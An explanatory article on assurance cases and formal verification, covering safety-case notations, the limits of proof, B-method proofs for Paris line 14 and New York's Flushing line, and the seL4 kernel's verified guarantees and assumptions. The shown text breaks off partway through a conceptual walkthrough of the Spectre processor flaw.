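# Assurance cases and formal verification for complex systems that cannot be proven safe

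## Assurance cases, proofs and the limits of proof

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use and environment. An assurance case for acceptable safety is usually called a safety case. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a formal specification under stated assumptions. Engineers use both for systems whose failure can kill people, such as railway signalling, aircraft controls and reactor protection. In several industries, a regulator must accept the safety case before the system may operate.

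Whoever decides whether to switch on a machine needs to know how it will behave where people will use it, but a proof applies only to a model of the machine. An assurance case therefore has to show why what was proved about the model should also hold for the machine in use. It also has to cover every property that nobody has proved.

Early safety rules came out of accidents. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, and industries adopted practices to stop it from happening again, as Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. Later standards set objectives instead. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 of them for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for why meeting them all is enough. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the demand for a written argument dates from the 1970s,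 and engineers began to organise that argument around explicit claims in the 1990s. The older approach has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. But a good record with familiar designs is weak evidence that a new kind of system is safe, so for new kinds of system an explicit argument is worth the effort.

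### The parts of an argument

Consider a machine with a motor-driven blade behind a hinged guard. The motor must never run with the guard open.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here it is the blade turning while the guard is open, and the hazard exists even when nobody is near. A claim is a statement that the case must support with further claims or with evidence, for example "the motor never runs with the guard open". Evidence is a record of an observation, test or analysis, such as the log of a bench test on the guard switch. Bloomfield and Rushby strictly separate claims, which are true or false of the world, from evidence, which only describes what somebody observed. A person therefore always has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the claim.

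An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support, such as "Nobody tampers with the guard switch". It can mark something the writer doesn't know, but Adelard, the London firm behind one of the two common notations, points out that it can also mark a matter that another party deals with.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) limits the whole assurance case to "a defined application in a defined environment". A case for the guarded machine in a factory with trained operators therefore does not show that the same machine is safe in a school workshop.

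### Two notations

Most published assurance cases use either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard. Both put the main claim at the top of a diagram and the evidence at the bottom, with the reasoning in between.

| Part of the argument | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
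| Reasoning that links a claim to its subclaims | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Condition on which the reasoning depends | Assumption (oval marked A) | Side claim, or side-warrant |

GSN has two more symbols, one for context (definitions, operating conditions) and one for justification (why the author chose this goal or strategy). A solid arrowhead means one element supports another, and a hollow arrowhead attaches context, an assumption or a justification. GSN differs from CAE more in emphasis than in symbols. CAE requires a substantial written justification of each step, whereas GSN emphasizes the argument's overall structure and lets the author leave out a strategy that seems obvious. Rushby dislikes such omissions because readers may supply different reasons for the missing step.

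The SCSC standard contains a small, widely used example. Its top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and two goals support it. The first is that the designers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and a strategy splits this into one goal per hazard. Formal verification supports the goal that hazard H1 has been eliminated. Fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of component faults that could cause it, supports the goals that H2 has a probability below one in a million per year and H3 below one in a thousand. The second supporting goal is that the software was developed to an integrity level, a grade of rigour, that suits the hazards.

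Rushby does not find the diagram persuasive, although it looks complete. The claim in one branch is about hazards and the claim in the other is about a method of working, and nothing connects the software to the hazards it might cause or prevent. In his revision, the integrity levels become assumptions inside the fault-tree analyses for H2 and H3, where they bear on a failure rate. The SCSC standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

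### Deductive and inductive support

A step in an argument is deductive if the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the claim. It is inductive if the premises support the claim, perhaps strongly, but could all be true while the claim is false. A thousand successful tests of a switch support the claim that it will work tomorrow only inductively. (Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a deductive method.)

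"H1, H2 and H3 are under control" does not deductively guarantee "all hazards are under control" without the premise that no other hazards exist. Even then, as Rushby notes, the step fails if two hazards can combine into something worse than either. Arguing component by component can also fail. If every part of a program never crashes, the program never crashes, but an aircraft is not safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Sometimes the subclaims must differ from one another. For example, a system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds if its three stages take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and the mechanism joining them adds at most 1.

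Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Where a step falls short, they add a side claim that would make it deductive and then look for evidence for that claim. While a design is unfinished, they can use a placeholder side claim that something is missing, which stays visibly unsupported until somebody deals with it. Some doubt remains, because the evidence that no hazard has been overlooked, for example, is a hazard analysis done by people who may have overlooked one. But the doubt is now stated in one sentence that a reviewer can challenge. A specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong is called a defeater.

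Evidence needs its own test. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether an item discriminates between the claim and its negation, and one measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. Suppose that a sound guard switch passes a month of bench tests with probability 0.99 and a badly designed one with probability 0.2. The measure comes to 0.66. Suppose instead that the evidence is a supplier's certificate, which sound designs obtain with probability 0.99 and bad ones with probability 0.95. The measure falls to 0.02, so the certificate is nearly worthless although it agrees with the claim. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting in actual numbers, and settle for low, medium and high. The useful part is having to ask how likely the same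 evidence would be if the claim were false.

### What a proof establishes

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. To be used in a proof, it must be written in a formal language, with every symbol defined. A model is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the steps that lead from one to another. It may be an abstract diagram, or the program text together with rules for what each instruction does. A proof is a finite chain of statements, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, that ends with the statement that the model meets the specification. Three families of software tools find or check proofs.

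In theorem proving, a person states the theorem and guides a program towards a proof, and the program checks every step of the proof. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the proof usually uses mathematical induction. The engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that implies the specification, then shows that it is true at the start and that it stays true after every step the machine can take. The invariant is then always true, however many states the machine has. This method takes expert effort, because an invariant strong enough to stay true after every step can be hard to find.

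Model checking needs less guidance. The tool begins with the initial states of a finite model, follows every possible transition, and stops when it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, it prints the path that led there, which an engineer can replay and use as a bug report. Modern tools usually represent very large sets of states with a single logical formula instead of listing states one at a time.

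Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with coarser descriptions that are easier to calculate with. If a program's variable x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 5 lies between 5 and 15, so one calculation shows that dividing by x + 5 is safe for every value of x. The description always includes every value that can occur, so if the tool finds no possible error of the kind it checks for, that proves there is none. The description may also include values that cannot occur, which can cause false alarms. The same interval arithmetic puts x − x between −10 and 10, although it is always 0, so a tool using this method will wrongly warn that dividing by x − x + 1 could mean dividing by zero.

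Whatever the technique, the result has the same general form, which Rushby and Shankar, in *Assurance for Complex Systems*, write as

A1, …, An, S ⊢ R.

A formal proof shows that the assumptions A1 to An, together with the system S, entail the requirement R. It covers every case the assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Rushby and Shankar see a second benefit in listing the assumptions. The proof cannot be completed until every assumption it needs is on the list, and engineers can then ask of each one what happens if it is false and how it could become false.

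The list is complete only in the sense that it contains everything the deduction requires. The deduction can be valid even if S misdescribes the real machine or the assumptions are false. The assumptions may even contradict each other, and because contradictory assumptions entail every requirement, a mistake in them can make a proof succeed. Rushby therefore treats a formal verification as one item of evidence, much like a calculation of the airflow over a wing, and wants the assurance case to argue that it is credible. That argument has to address whether the theorem means the same as the plain-language claim, whether the model matches both the program and its compiled code, and why the verification tool should be trusted.

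### Why a proof may be missing

Several obstacles can lead people to say that a system "cannot be proven safe", and the remedies have little in common.

One limit is undecidability. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it ever runs a motor with the guard open. For any program P, we could build a new program that first runs P with the motor disconnected and then, if P finishes, connects the motor and runs it with the guard open. The new program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so the algorithm could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

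This theorem is about all programs at once, so it does not show that any particular program lacks a proof. Engineers can write programs that are easier to verify by putting a fixed bound on every loop, allocating all memory in advance and keeping the safety-critical part small. The theorem does not apply to programs with a fixed, finite memory, since a tool could in principle visit all their states.

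A system may have too many states to check one by one. Three hundred Boolean variables give 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, and a tool that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 10^73 years. This state explosion problem limits brute-force checking, but the number of states is a poor guide to whether a given proof is feasible. If the requirement concerns only two of the 300 variables, and the other 298 cannot influence them, a tool can discard the 298. An inductive proof does not enumerate states at all. Only some large systems have a structure that permits such shortcuts, but designers have a good deal of control over whether theirs does.

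Faster computers and better algorithms ease both of these limits on search, but they don't help when nobody can write the system's specification. Engineers can easily formalise "the motor never runs with the guard open", but not "the camera software recognises every pedestrian", because no one has a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. They can formalise fragments of such a specification, such as the requirement that a slight change in brightness should not change the answer, but a proof of a fragment covers only that fragment.

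Even when a specification exists, it can be wrong. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because some fuel tanks had run critically low, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam. According to Rushby and Shankar, two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the output. Both had faults, and the one selected as healthier could not send any output. The backup did not take over because the two computers did not both count as failed. Rushby and Shankar hold that problems in certified aircraft software always lie in the requirements. If they are right, proving that the code met its requirements would not have removed such an error.

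The requirement that a car never hits a pedestrian is fairly clear, but proving it also takes assumptions about what pedestrians do. If the model allows for any behaviour, the requirement is false, because somebody can step out a metre in front of a moving car. Excluding such behaviour may make the proof possible, but the assumption will sometimes fail on a real street. An engineer can prove safety only between those extremes, and only where people, weather and traffic stay within the model's limits.

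Non-determinism does not belong on this list, although it is often included. A system is non-deterministic if the same state can lead to more than one next state, and verification tools routinely handle this by following every branch. The model of the guarded machine allows the operator to press the start button at any moment, so a proof over all branches holds whatever the operator does. If the probability of each branch is known, probabilistic model checking can calculate the probability of reaching a bad state. For example, if a network loses one stop message in a hundred, independently each time, and the controller sends the message three times, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. That figure depends on the loss rate and on the independence of the losses, and both need evidence.

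A trained neural network with fixed weights can be deterministic and still be hard to prove safe, because it may have no formal specification. Proofs are possible where a specification exists, as it does for some networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Switching off the random choice of words in a language model makes it give the same reply to a given prompt every time, but this does not help to prove that the replies are harmless, because nobody has a formal definition of "harmless".

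### The guarded motor, worked through

None of these obstacles applies to the machine with the guard, so it shows what remains to be argued when conditions for a proof are ideal. Suppose the controller is a small program that reads a switch on the guard and the start button a hundred times a second. It orders the motor to run if the switch reads "closed" and the operator is holding the button down. Otherwise it orders the motor to stop. Only one of the four input combinations produces an order to run, and in that one the switch reads "closed". This proves that the controller never orders the motor to run while the switch reads "open".

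This is a statement about a switch reading and an order. The requirement is about a guard and a blade. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, draws the line in just this place: a requirement is a condition on the environment, whereas a specification gives the programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Two assumptions bridge the gap here:

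- Whenever the guard is open, the switch reads "open".
- Whenever the controller orders a stop, the blade is not turning.

Together with the controller's specification, they imply that the blade never turns while the guard is open. The deduction is valid, but the conclusion is false for any real machine because a motor takes time to stop. If the blade coasts for two seconds, an operator who lifts the guard mid-cut is exposed to a moving blade.

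Checking the assumptions one by one exposes this, and the repair is a change of design. A bolt now holds the guard shut. The controller withdraws the bolt only after its stop order has stood for three seconds, and it orders the motor to run only while it is commanding the bolt to stay shut and a sensor reads "locked". Its memory consists of a motor order, a bolt order and a counter from 0 to 300, which makes 2 × 2 × 301 = 1,204 states. A model checker can cover all of them, with every possible timing of the button and the sensor, in a moment. What the proof leaves over is this:

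| Claim that still needs an argument | Possible evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads "locked" only while the bolt holds the guard shut | Sensor tests, inspection of the installed bolt | A contact sticks; the bolt slides out beside an open guard |
| The bolt releases the guard only on the controller's order | Strength tests, behaviour after a power cut | The bolt shears, or a spring withdraws it |
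| The wiring and the relay carry out every stop order | Circuit diagram, tests with deliberate faults | The relay's contacts weld together |
| The blade comes to rest within three seconds | Timed stops with the heaviest blade | The brake wears; somebody fits a heavier blade |
| The controller chip behaves as the model does | Tests on the chip, evidence about the compiler | A compiler error; corrupted memory |
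| Maintenance keeps all of this true for the life of the machine | Inspection schedule and records | A technician bypasses the sensor and forgets to restore it |

In an assurance case, the top level of this argument can be deductive. If the six claims and the controller proof hold, it follows that the blade does not turn with the guard open. The support for the six claims is inductive, because fifty timed stops do not guarantee the result of the next one.

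Better design can narrow some of these claims. If current flows through the sensor circuit only when the bolt is home, a broken wire reads as "unlocked" and the motor stays off. The engineers then have to argue only that no fault will feed current into the line while the contact is open, instead of arguing that the wire will never break. Such a fault is much rarer than a broken wire, and they can guard against it with the layout of the cable. The maintenance claim is harder to narrow this way. An operator who finds the three-second wait tiresome may tape the sensor contact shut, and the argument then depends on how the factory trains and supervises people, and on whether anyone inspects the machine before the next shift.

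## Driverless metro trains: proof in a closed environment

Paris Métro line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Computers on the trains and beside the track calculate where each train is and how far and how fast it may go, and they determine when to apply the emergency brake. An error in that software could send two trains into the same stretch of tunnel, so its developers wrote the safety-critical part in B, a formal method that Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s. With B, developers start from a mathematical specification and turn it into a program in small steps, proving at each step that the new version still meets the requirements of the previous one.

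### From specification to code

A simplified version of one of these functions shows how the method works. The line has n sections, numbered in the direction of travel. The program receives p, the section that contains the front of a train, and O, the set of sections that other trains occupy. It must choose m, the last section the train may enter.

A B specification takes the form of an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. Here the invariant is

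p ≤ m ≤ n, and no section from p + 1 to m is in O.

The only operation reads new values of p and O and picks any m that satisfies the invariant. The specification leaves open how to find such an m.

The developer then refines the machine, which means replacing it with a more concrete one. An array of true and false values takes the place of the set O, with occ[i] true exactly when section i is in O. A loop takes the place of the free choice: start with m = p, and add 1 to m as long as m < n and occ[m + 1] is false. For each refinement a software tool generates proof obligations, the formulas that the developer must prove before the step counts as correct. For this loop they amount to the following:

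- The invariant holds at the start, because there are no sections between p + 1 and p.
- If the invariant holds before the loop adds 1 to m, it holds afterwards, because occ[m + 1] was false.
- The loop ends, because n − m shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

If the programmer types occ[m] instead of occ[m + 1], the loop still gives the right answer on an empty line, but with a train ahead it lets the second train into the first occupied section. The second obligation then cannot be proved, because section m being clear implies nothing about section m + 1. Once the refinement is concrete enough, a code generator translates it into an ordinary programming language (Ada for line 14).

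The real models were much larger. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that line 14 took more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved over 90% of these automatically, and people guided the proofs of 8.1%, or about 2,250. The later airport shuttle at Roissy took 183,000 lines of B and 43,610 obligations, of which only 3.3% needed manual work. Neither project ran unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, on the safety-critical components. The developers tested only the integrated software and the whole system.

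*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented line 14 as a successful use of B in a large project. The developers reported that they generated about 86,000 lines of Ada and found no faults in it during later tests or the first months of service. That is a good result for software of this size, though it comes from the people who built it. A few months without an accident also cannot confirm a failure rate that has to be far lower than once in a human lifetime.

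The proof covered only part of what runs on the computers. According to slides from the Paris transport operator RATP, which Atelier B (2001) publishes, the method applies only to sequential code that nothing interrupts, and does not cover real-time behaviour or the underlying system software. The track data also needs separate checking, because a proved program that holds the wrong position for a switch will still use it in its calculations. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, describe this problem for the San Juan metro, where the proof of the control software rested on assumptions about the track layout. The prover ran out of memory on about 80 of the properties that the data had to satisfy, so they turned to ProB, a model checker. In an early trial of ProB, according to ter Beek and colleagues, Siemens engineers expected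 it to find three errors in data they had deliberately corrupted. It found those and a fourth, a real defect that manual review had missed.

### Proving that trains cannot collide

The toy program has a more serious gap. If a section just ahead of a moving train becomes occupied, the program moves m back towards the train, perhaps to within the train's stopping distance. The program still meets its specification, but the trains may collide. A proof that rules this out has to account for brakes, gradients and the people who operate the railway.

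CLEARSY, a French engineering firm, built such a proof for New York's subway line 7, the Flushing line, between 2010 and 2012. The line was getting a new control system from Thales, in which trains calculate their own position and receive their limits by radio. The system drives the trains, but they are not driverless. The team set out to prove that trains cannot collide with each other or derail on a wrongly set or unlocked switch, and that trains under computer control cannot exceed their speed limits (Sabatier and Burdy, *System level formal verification*, 2013).

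The team derived the first two properties from a single statement about protection zones. At every moment, each train has a zone of track that contains no obstacle and no unlocked switch, and no two zones overlap. If Tᵢ is the stretch of track under train i and Zᵢ is its zone, then

Tᵢ ⊆ Zᵢ for every train, and Zᵢ ∩ Zⱼ = ∅ for every pair of trains, so Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ = ∅.

Requiring each train to stay inside its own zone is too weak by itself, because the condition would still hold if two trains collided head-on exactly where their zones touch and each stopped the other. The statement to be proved therefore also requires that each train could stay inside its present zone using only its own brakes. The proof is by induction over every permitted change to a zone.

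Extending a zone is easy to justify, but shortening its front is harder, as the toy program showed. Sabatier and Burdy work through a simplified case. A train is approaching a signal at position F, and the railway's control staff want to cancel its route and then move a switch beyond the signal. The train operator can see the signal from position V onwards and, on seeing red, stops within distance D and time S. If the train has already passed position A at the moment of cancellation, the equipment keeps the switch locked for a further time L. The arrangement is safe if

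V + D < F, A + D < F and L > S.

A train that has not yet reached V, or has not yet reached A, stops before the signal. A train that has passed both detects the red light at once and stops while the switch is still locked. If it stops beyond the signal, the track equipment detects it and keeps the switch locked.

The argument is valid, but two of its assumptions are slightly false on real track. The operator loses sight of the signal a little before F, and the equipment detects the train a little after F. If a train is standing in that gap when the staff cancel the route, its operator cannot see the signal turn red and the equipment has not registered that the train has passed. After time L, the switch can move in front of the train.

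The whole Flushing proof needed many such assumptions. Here are some of them, with what could happen if they were false:

| Subject | Assumption | Possible result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | The emergency brake always delivers a guaranteed minimum force | A train overruns its limit |
| Wheels | The two axles with speed sensors never slip at the same time | The computer misjudges the train's position |
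| Track | Gradients in the database match the real ones | A train brakes too late on a downhill stretch |
| Train detection | No track circuit reports an occupied section as free | The system lets a second train into the section |
| Radio | Nobody forges a message | A train accepts a false limit |
| Staff | An operator who restarts a failed train by hand drives by sight to the next signal | The train runs into one standing ahead |

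CLEARSY collected the assumptions in a plain-English "book of assumptions", which also lists the kind of expert who can check each one. About half of the effort went into finding the reasoning with the designers, a third into writing and proving the B models, and the rest into documents and proofreading. *Using Formal Proof and B Method at System Level* (Sabatier, 2016) reports a flaw that only the formal step revealed. The braking calculation could be wrong if a train rolled backwards slightly while its motors were still cutting out. The slopes on the real line probably made this impossible, but nobody had checked.

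The Flushing proof goes down to the algorithms but excludes the program code and the wiring of the interlocking, the equipment that locks switches and clears signals. The line 14 proof runs from a software specification to code, so it would not detect an error in the specification. Neither kind of proof replaces the other, and some systems have had both. Ter Beek and colleagues report that Alstom developed a trackside controller in B, and that a second, system-level model linked the trains' actual positions to the protection zones that the software calculated.

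### The proof inside the safety case

In Europe, a supplier of electronic signalling has to present a safety case under the standard EN 50129. According to Railway News' *Europe's EN 50129*, the safety case usually contains a definition of the system, reports on quality management and safety management, and a technical safety report with the hazard analyses, calculations and test results. A proof belongs in the technical report, as evidence for particular claims. The standard also distinguishes a generic safety case, for a product or a class of applications, from a specific one for a particular installation. This distinction suits software like line 14's, because a supplier can reuse the proof of the general program but has to justify the track data for each line.

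CLEARSY's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* calls the Flushing result "an element for the safety assessment"; the proof does not determine whether the railway may open. The line's independent safety assessor was the American company Battelle, which, according to CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020), later hired CLEARSY for similar work on the Culver line. Sabatier notes that the standards favour formal methods mainly for software and leave the assessor to judge how much a system-level proof is worth.

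For software, EN 50129 refers to a companion standard, which was EN 50128 until EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced it. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, grades software by safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 4 the most demanding. EN 50716 "highly recommends" formal methods at SIL 1 to 4, but a supplier need only choose at least one of ten modelling techniques, which also include flow diagrams. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, notes that EN 50128 gave formal methods this rank only at SIL 3 and 4. Ter Beek and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they call formal methods "mandatory" at the highest level.

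The current rules list formal proof of program components separately and highly recommend it at SIL 3 and 4. At those levels, a supplier may choose between proof and static analysis, which examines code without running it, but must test the components in either case. Line 14's developers skipped unit tests. The current rules allow this to some extent, because a supplier may reach the required test coverage during integration tests.

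Hardware faults need a different kind of argument. Engineers estimate how often components fail and design the equipment so that most failures stop the train. Sabatier and Burdy give the target for a head-on collision as fewer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in about 114,000 years. If the proof shows that a collision requires at least one of k assumptions to be false, and assumption i fails with probability qᵢ in a given hour, then

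P(collision in that hour) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ.

If 50 assumptions had equal shares, each qᵢ would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This bound is pessimistic, because most slipping wheels and broken sensors do not lead to a collision, but it shows why a proof with many assumptions still needs a careful study of failures. The sum also requires a number for every assumption, and there is no obvious rate for forged radio messages or operator carelessness.

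A proof also cannot establish that the team chose the right properties. The Flushing statement does not cover fire, smoke, electrocution or assault. Somebody has to identify those dangers in a risk analysis and decide how much risk is acceptable. Sabatier and Burdy state explicitly that this is a human judgement.

### What made the proofs possible

A metro is unusually easy to describe. Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most people and vehicles off the track, so a model can assume that trains are the only large moving objects and that none suddenly appears in the middle of the line. Trains cannot swerve, and the interlocking follows fixed rules for when each switch may move. Engineers can measure the brakes and calculate a worst-case stopping distance, although gradients can double it. Engineers can also measure a car's brakes, but a car on an open road has none of the other advantages.

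A metro train can also reach a safe state after most failures by stopping. If the on-board computer loses the train's position, the train can stop, and the trains behind it will stop too. If stopping were not safe, the designers would have to prove that the system keeps working after each failure, which is much harder. A burning train in a tunnel is an exception, since stopping there may be the worst choice. Fire is one of the hazards that the Flushing proof does not cover.

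The environment does not have to be perfectly uniform. Some trains on the Flushing line still run under manual control, and the proof covers them by relying on trip stops, trackside devices that trigger the brakes of a train that passes a red signal. But each such exception adds assumptions about equipment and staff to the proof.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Rail operators still use these methods, though much of the recent work concerns interlockings and relies on model checking. Ter Beek and colleagues list a project at RATP, from 2024 to 2026, to verify the safety of a family of relay-based interlockings. They also list ARGOS, a programme at the French national railway SNCF that involves interlockings from Hitachi and Thales. It began in 2023 and was still running in 2026. They describe formal checking of track data as standard practice worldwide, but one of them works at CLEARSY, which sells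 such checks. Their list of projects also does not show how many accidents the methods prevented.

The standards are changing slowly. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, came out in May with more guidance on cybersecurity and safety-related tools. Countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" in software architecture at SIL 1 to 4. *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a draft amendment that would clarify the guidance on that point without changing the technical requirements.

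## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what a proof assumes

The Flushing line proof assumes that nobody forges a radio message. A similar assumption would be unsafe for most computers, because they run programs that contain errors or that an attacker has taken over. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is meant to limit the damage such programs can do. It controls when each program runs, which parts of memory it may use, and which other programs it may exchange messages with. The kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undo every other protection on the machine.

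A drone might have one computer that runs both its camera software and the software that passes commands to the autopilot. If the kernel keeps the two programs apart, an attacker who takes over the camera software can see the pictures but cannot steer the drone. If it doesn't, an argument that nobody can hijack the drone must also cover every line of the camera software.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the few mechanisms that need full privileges. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. A program can act on an object, such as a block of memory or another program, only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to the object together with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them.

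### From the specification to machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, which differ, for example, in how they describe choosing the next program to run. In the abstract specification, the kernel picks any program that is ready, or idles. The executable specification adds an algorithm that searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same search with pointers and packed bits.

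The team linked the levels by refinement, as line 14's developers did. Let R(σ, s) mean that state σ of the specification corresponds to state s of the code. The team proved that

if R(σ, s) and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′).

By induction, every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. In the model, programs running on the kernel can change their own memory in any way, so the result covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. As long as the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over with an overlong input.

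The team spent most of its effort proving more than 150 invariants. One is that every reference the kernel might still use points to an object of the expected type. Deleting an object could break this invariant, because a forgotten reference elsewhere would then point to memory with new contents. The team therefore needed a chain of further invariants to show that a quick local check is enough to make deletion safe.

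In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof left out the assembly and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 verified lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. One feature added later affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify.

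Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work then revealed another 144. Most were slips. For example, the ARM chip's interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for 0.

The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. According to the seL4 project, this assumption is no longer necessary on some processors, because automatic tools now prove that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does.

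### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could meet its specification and still let one program interfere with another, if the specification allowed it. Researchers therefore proved separately that the specification enforces isolation, and the refinement proof extends much of that result to the code.

Integrity means that a program cannot change any data unless the access policy allows it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) gives the example of a component A whose only right over component B is to send it messages. A can affect nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and execution state. A companion theorem shows that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it.

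Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn about another program without permission, and ordinary refinement does not preserve it. The abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. Code that runs program X when a secret bit is 1 and program Y when it is 0 meets that specification, but the fact that X is running reveals the bit to X. A confidentiality proof has to rule out such choices. The seL4 proof covers confidentiality only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on a timetable. Its first version also required that devices have no direct memory access, that device interrupts not be delivered, and that the communication channels between partitions not change, according to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the work took place. Such conditions are easier to accept in a small controller than in a server.

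Researchers are still extending the proofs. Until this year, developers had to compile one fixed timetable into the kernel. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company whose chief scientist is Klein, announced a verified change that lets a system switch timetables between phases of operation. Later that month, the company finished the first functional-correctness proof for MCS, a configuration for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor. That proof covers RISC-V processors, and the version for 64-bit Arm (AArch64) is still to come. In August, Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, which already had proofs of functional correctness and integrity.

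An assurance case that relies on seL4's verification has to name the processor, the configuration and the theorem, because "seL4 is verified" is too vague. For instance, the standard version that runs one kernel across several processor cores is still unverified.

### The published assumptions

Everything that a proof relies on but does not itself prove is its trusted base. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base in plain language:

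| Assumption | What can support it |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code (about 340 lines on ARM) is correct | Manual review |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Choice of processor, tests, operation within its rated limits |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly | Manual review and frequent tests |
| The boot code (about 1,200 lines) brings the kernel into the right initial state | Manual review |
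| The team found every condition that the kernel's own view of memory depends on | Expert review, because the proof tool does not check this for completeness |
| No device overwrites the kernel by direct memory access | No such devices, verified drivers, or hardware that restricts the devices |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (confidentiality only) | None, because the project knows that this is false |
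| The logic is consistent, and the proof tool checked this proof correctly | Long use of the logic, and a small independent proof checker |

The project considers the last row the smallest concern for users, and its record supports this. It reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compiler. These reports come from the kernel's own developers, but the code and proofs are public, so outsiders can look for a counterexample.

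Address translation shows how a hardware assumption can fail. Each program uses its own memory addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones using a table that the kernel maintains. Because looking up the table is slow, the processor keeps recent conversions in a small store, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Suppose the kernel takes a block of memory from program A and gives it to program B. It updates the table, but the TLB may still hold the old entry, and until the kernel clears that entry, A can write to memory that now belongs to B. The model used in the proof has no TLB, so the theorems would all still hold in the model even if a programmer forgot to make the kernel clear the entry. In 2009, Klein and colleagues relied on ordinary testing to check that the kernel managed the TLB correctly. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a formal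 model of the TLB.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or hostile driver can make the card overwrite the kernel. The driver runs as an ordinary program, but its isolation from the rest of the system depends on its own behavior. The system's designer has to verify the driver, do without the device, or use a second memory-protection unit that limits where the device can write.

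### Timing channels and Spectre

The seL4 proof covers leaks through the data that the kernel stores, but not leaks through timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read much faster than main memory. If a program reads different parts of memory depending on a secret key, it pushes different data out of the cache. Another program can time its own reads to work out which of its data is gone, and so learn something about the key.

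In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a set of flaws in most of the processors then in use. To save time, these processors predict which way a program will branch and carry on before they know whether the prediction was right. If it was wrong, they discard the results. Consider a routine that looks up element i of a 16-element array A of byte values, after checking the index:

if i < 16, then x = A[i] and y = B[64 · x].

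An attacker who can call this routine and can also read the array B proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker calls the routine many times with a valid i, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then chooses an i far beyond the end of A, where a secret byte is stored. Say the byte is 83.
3. While the check is still pending, the processor reads the secret and loads B[64 · 83] into the cache.
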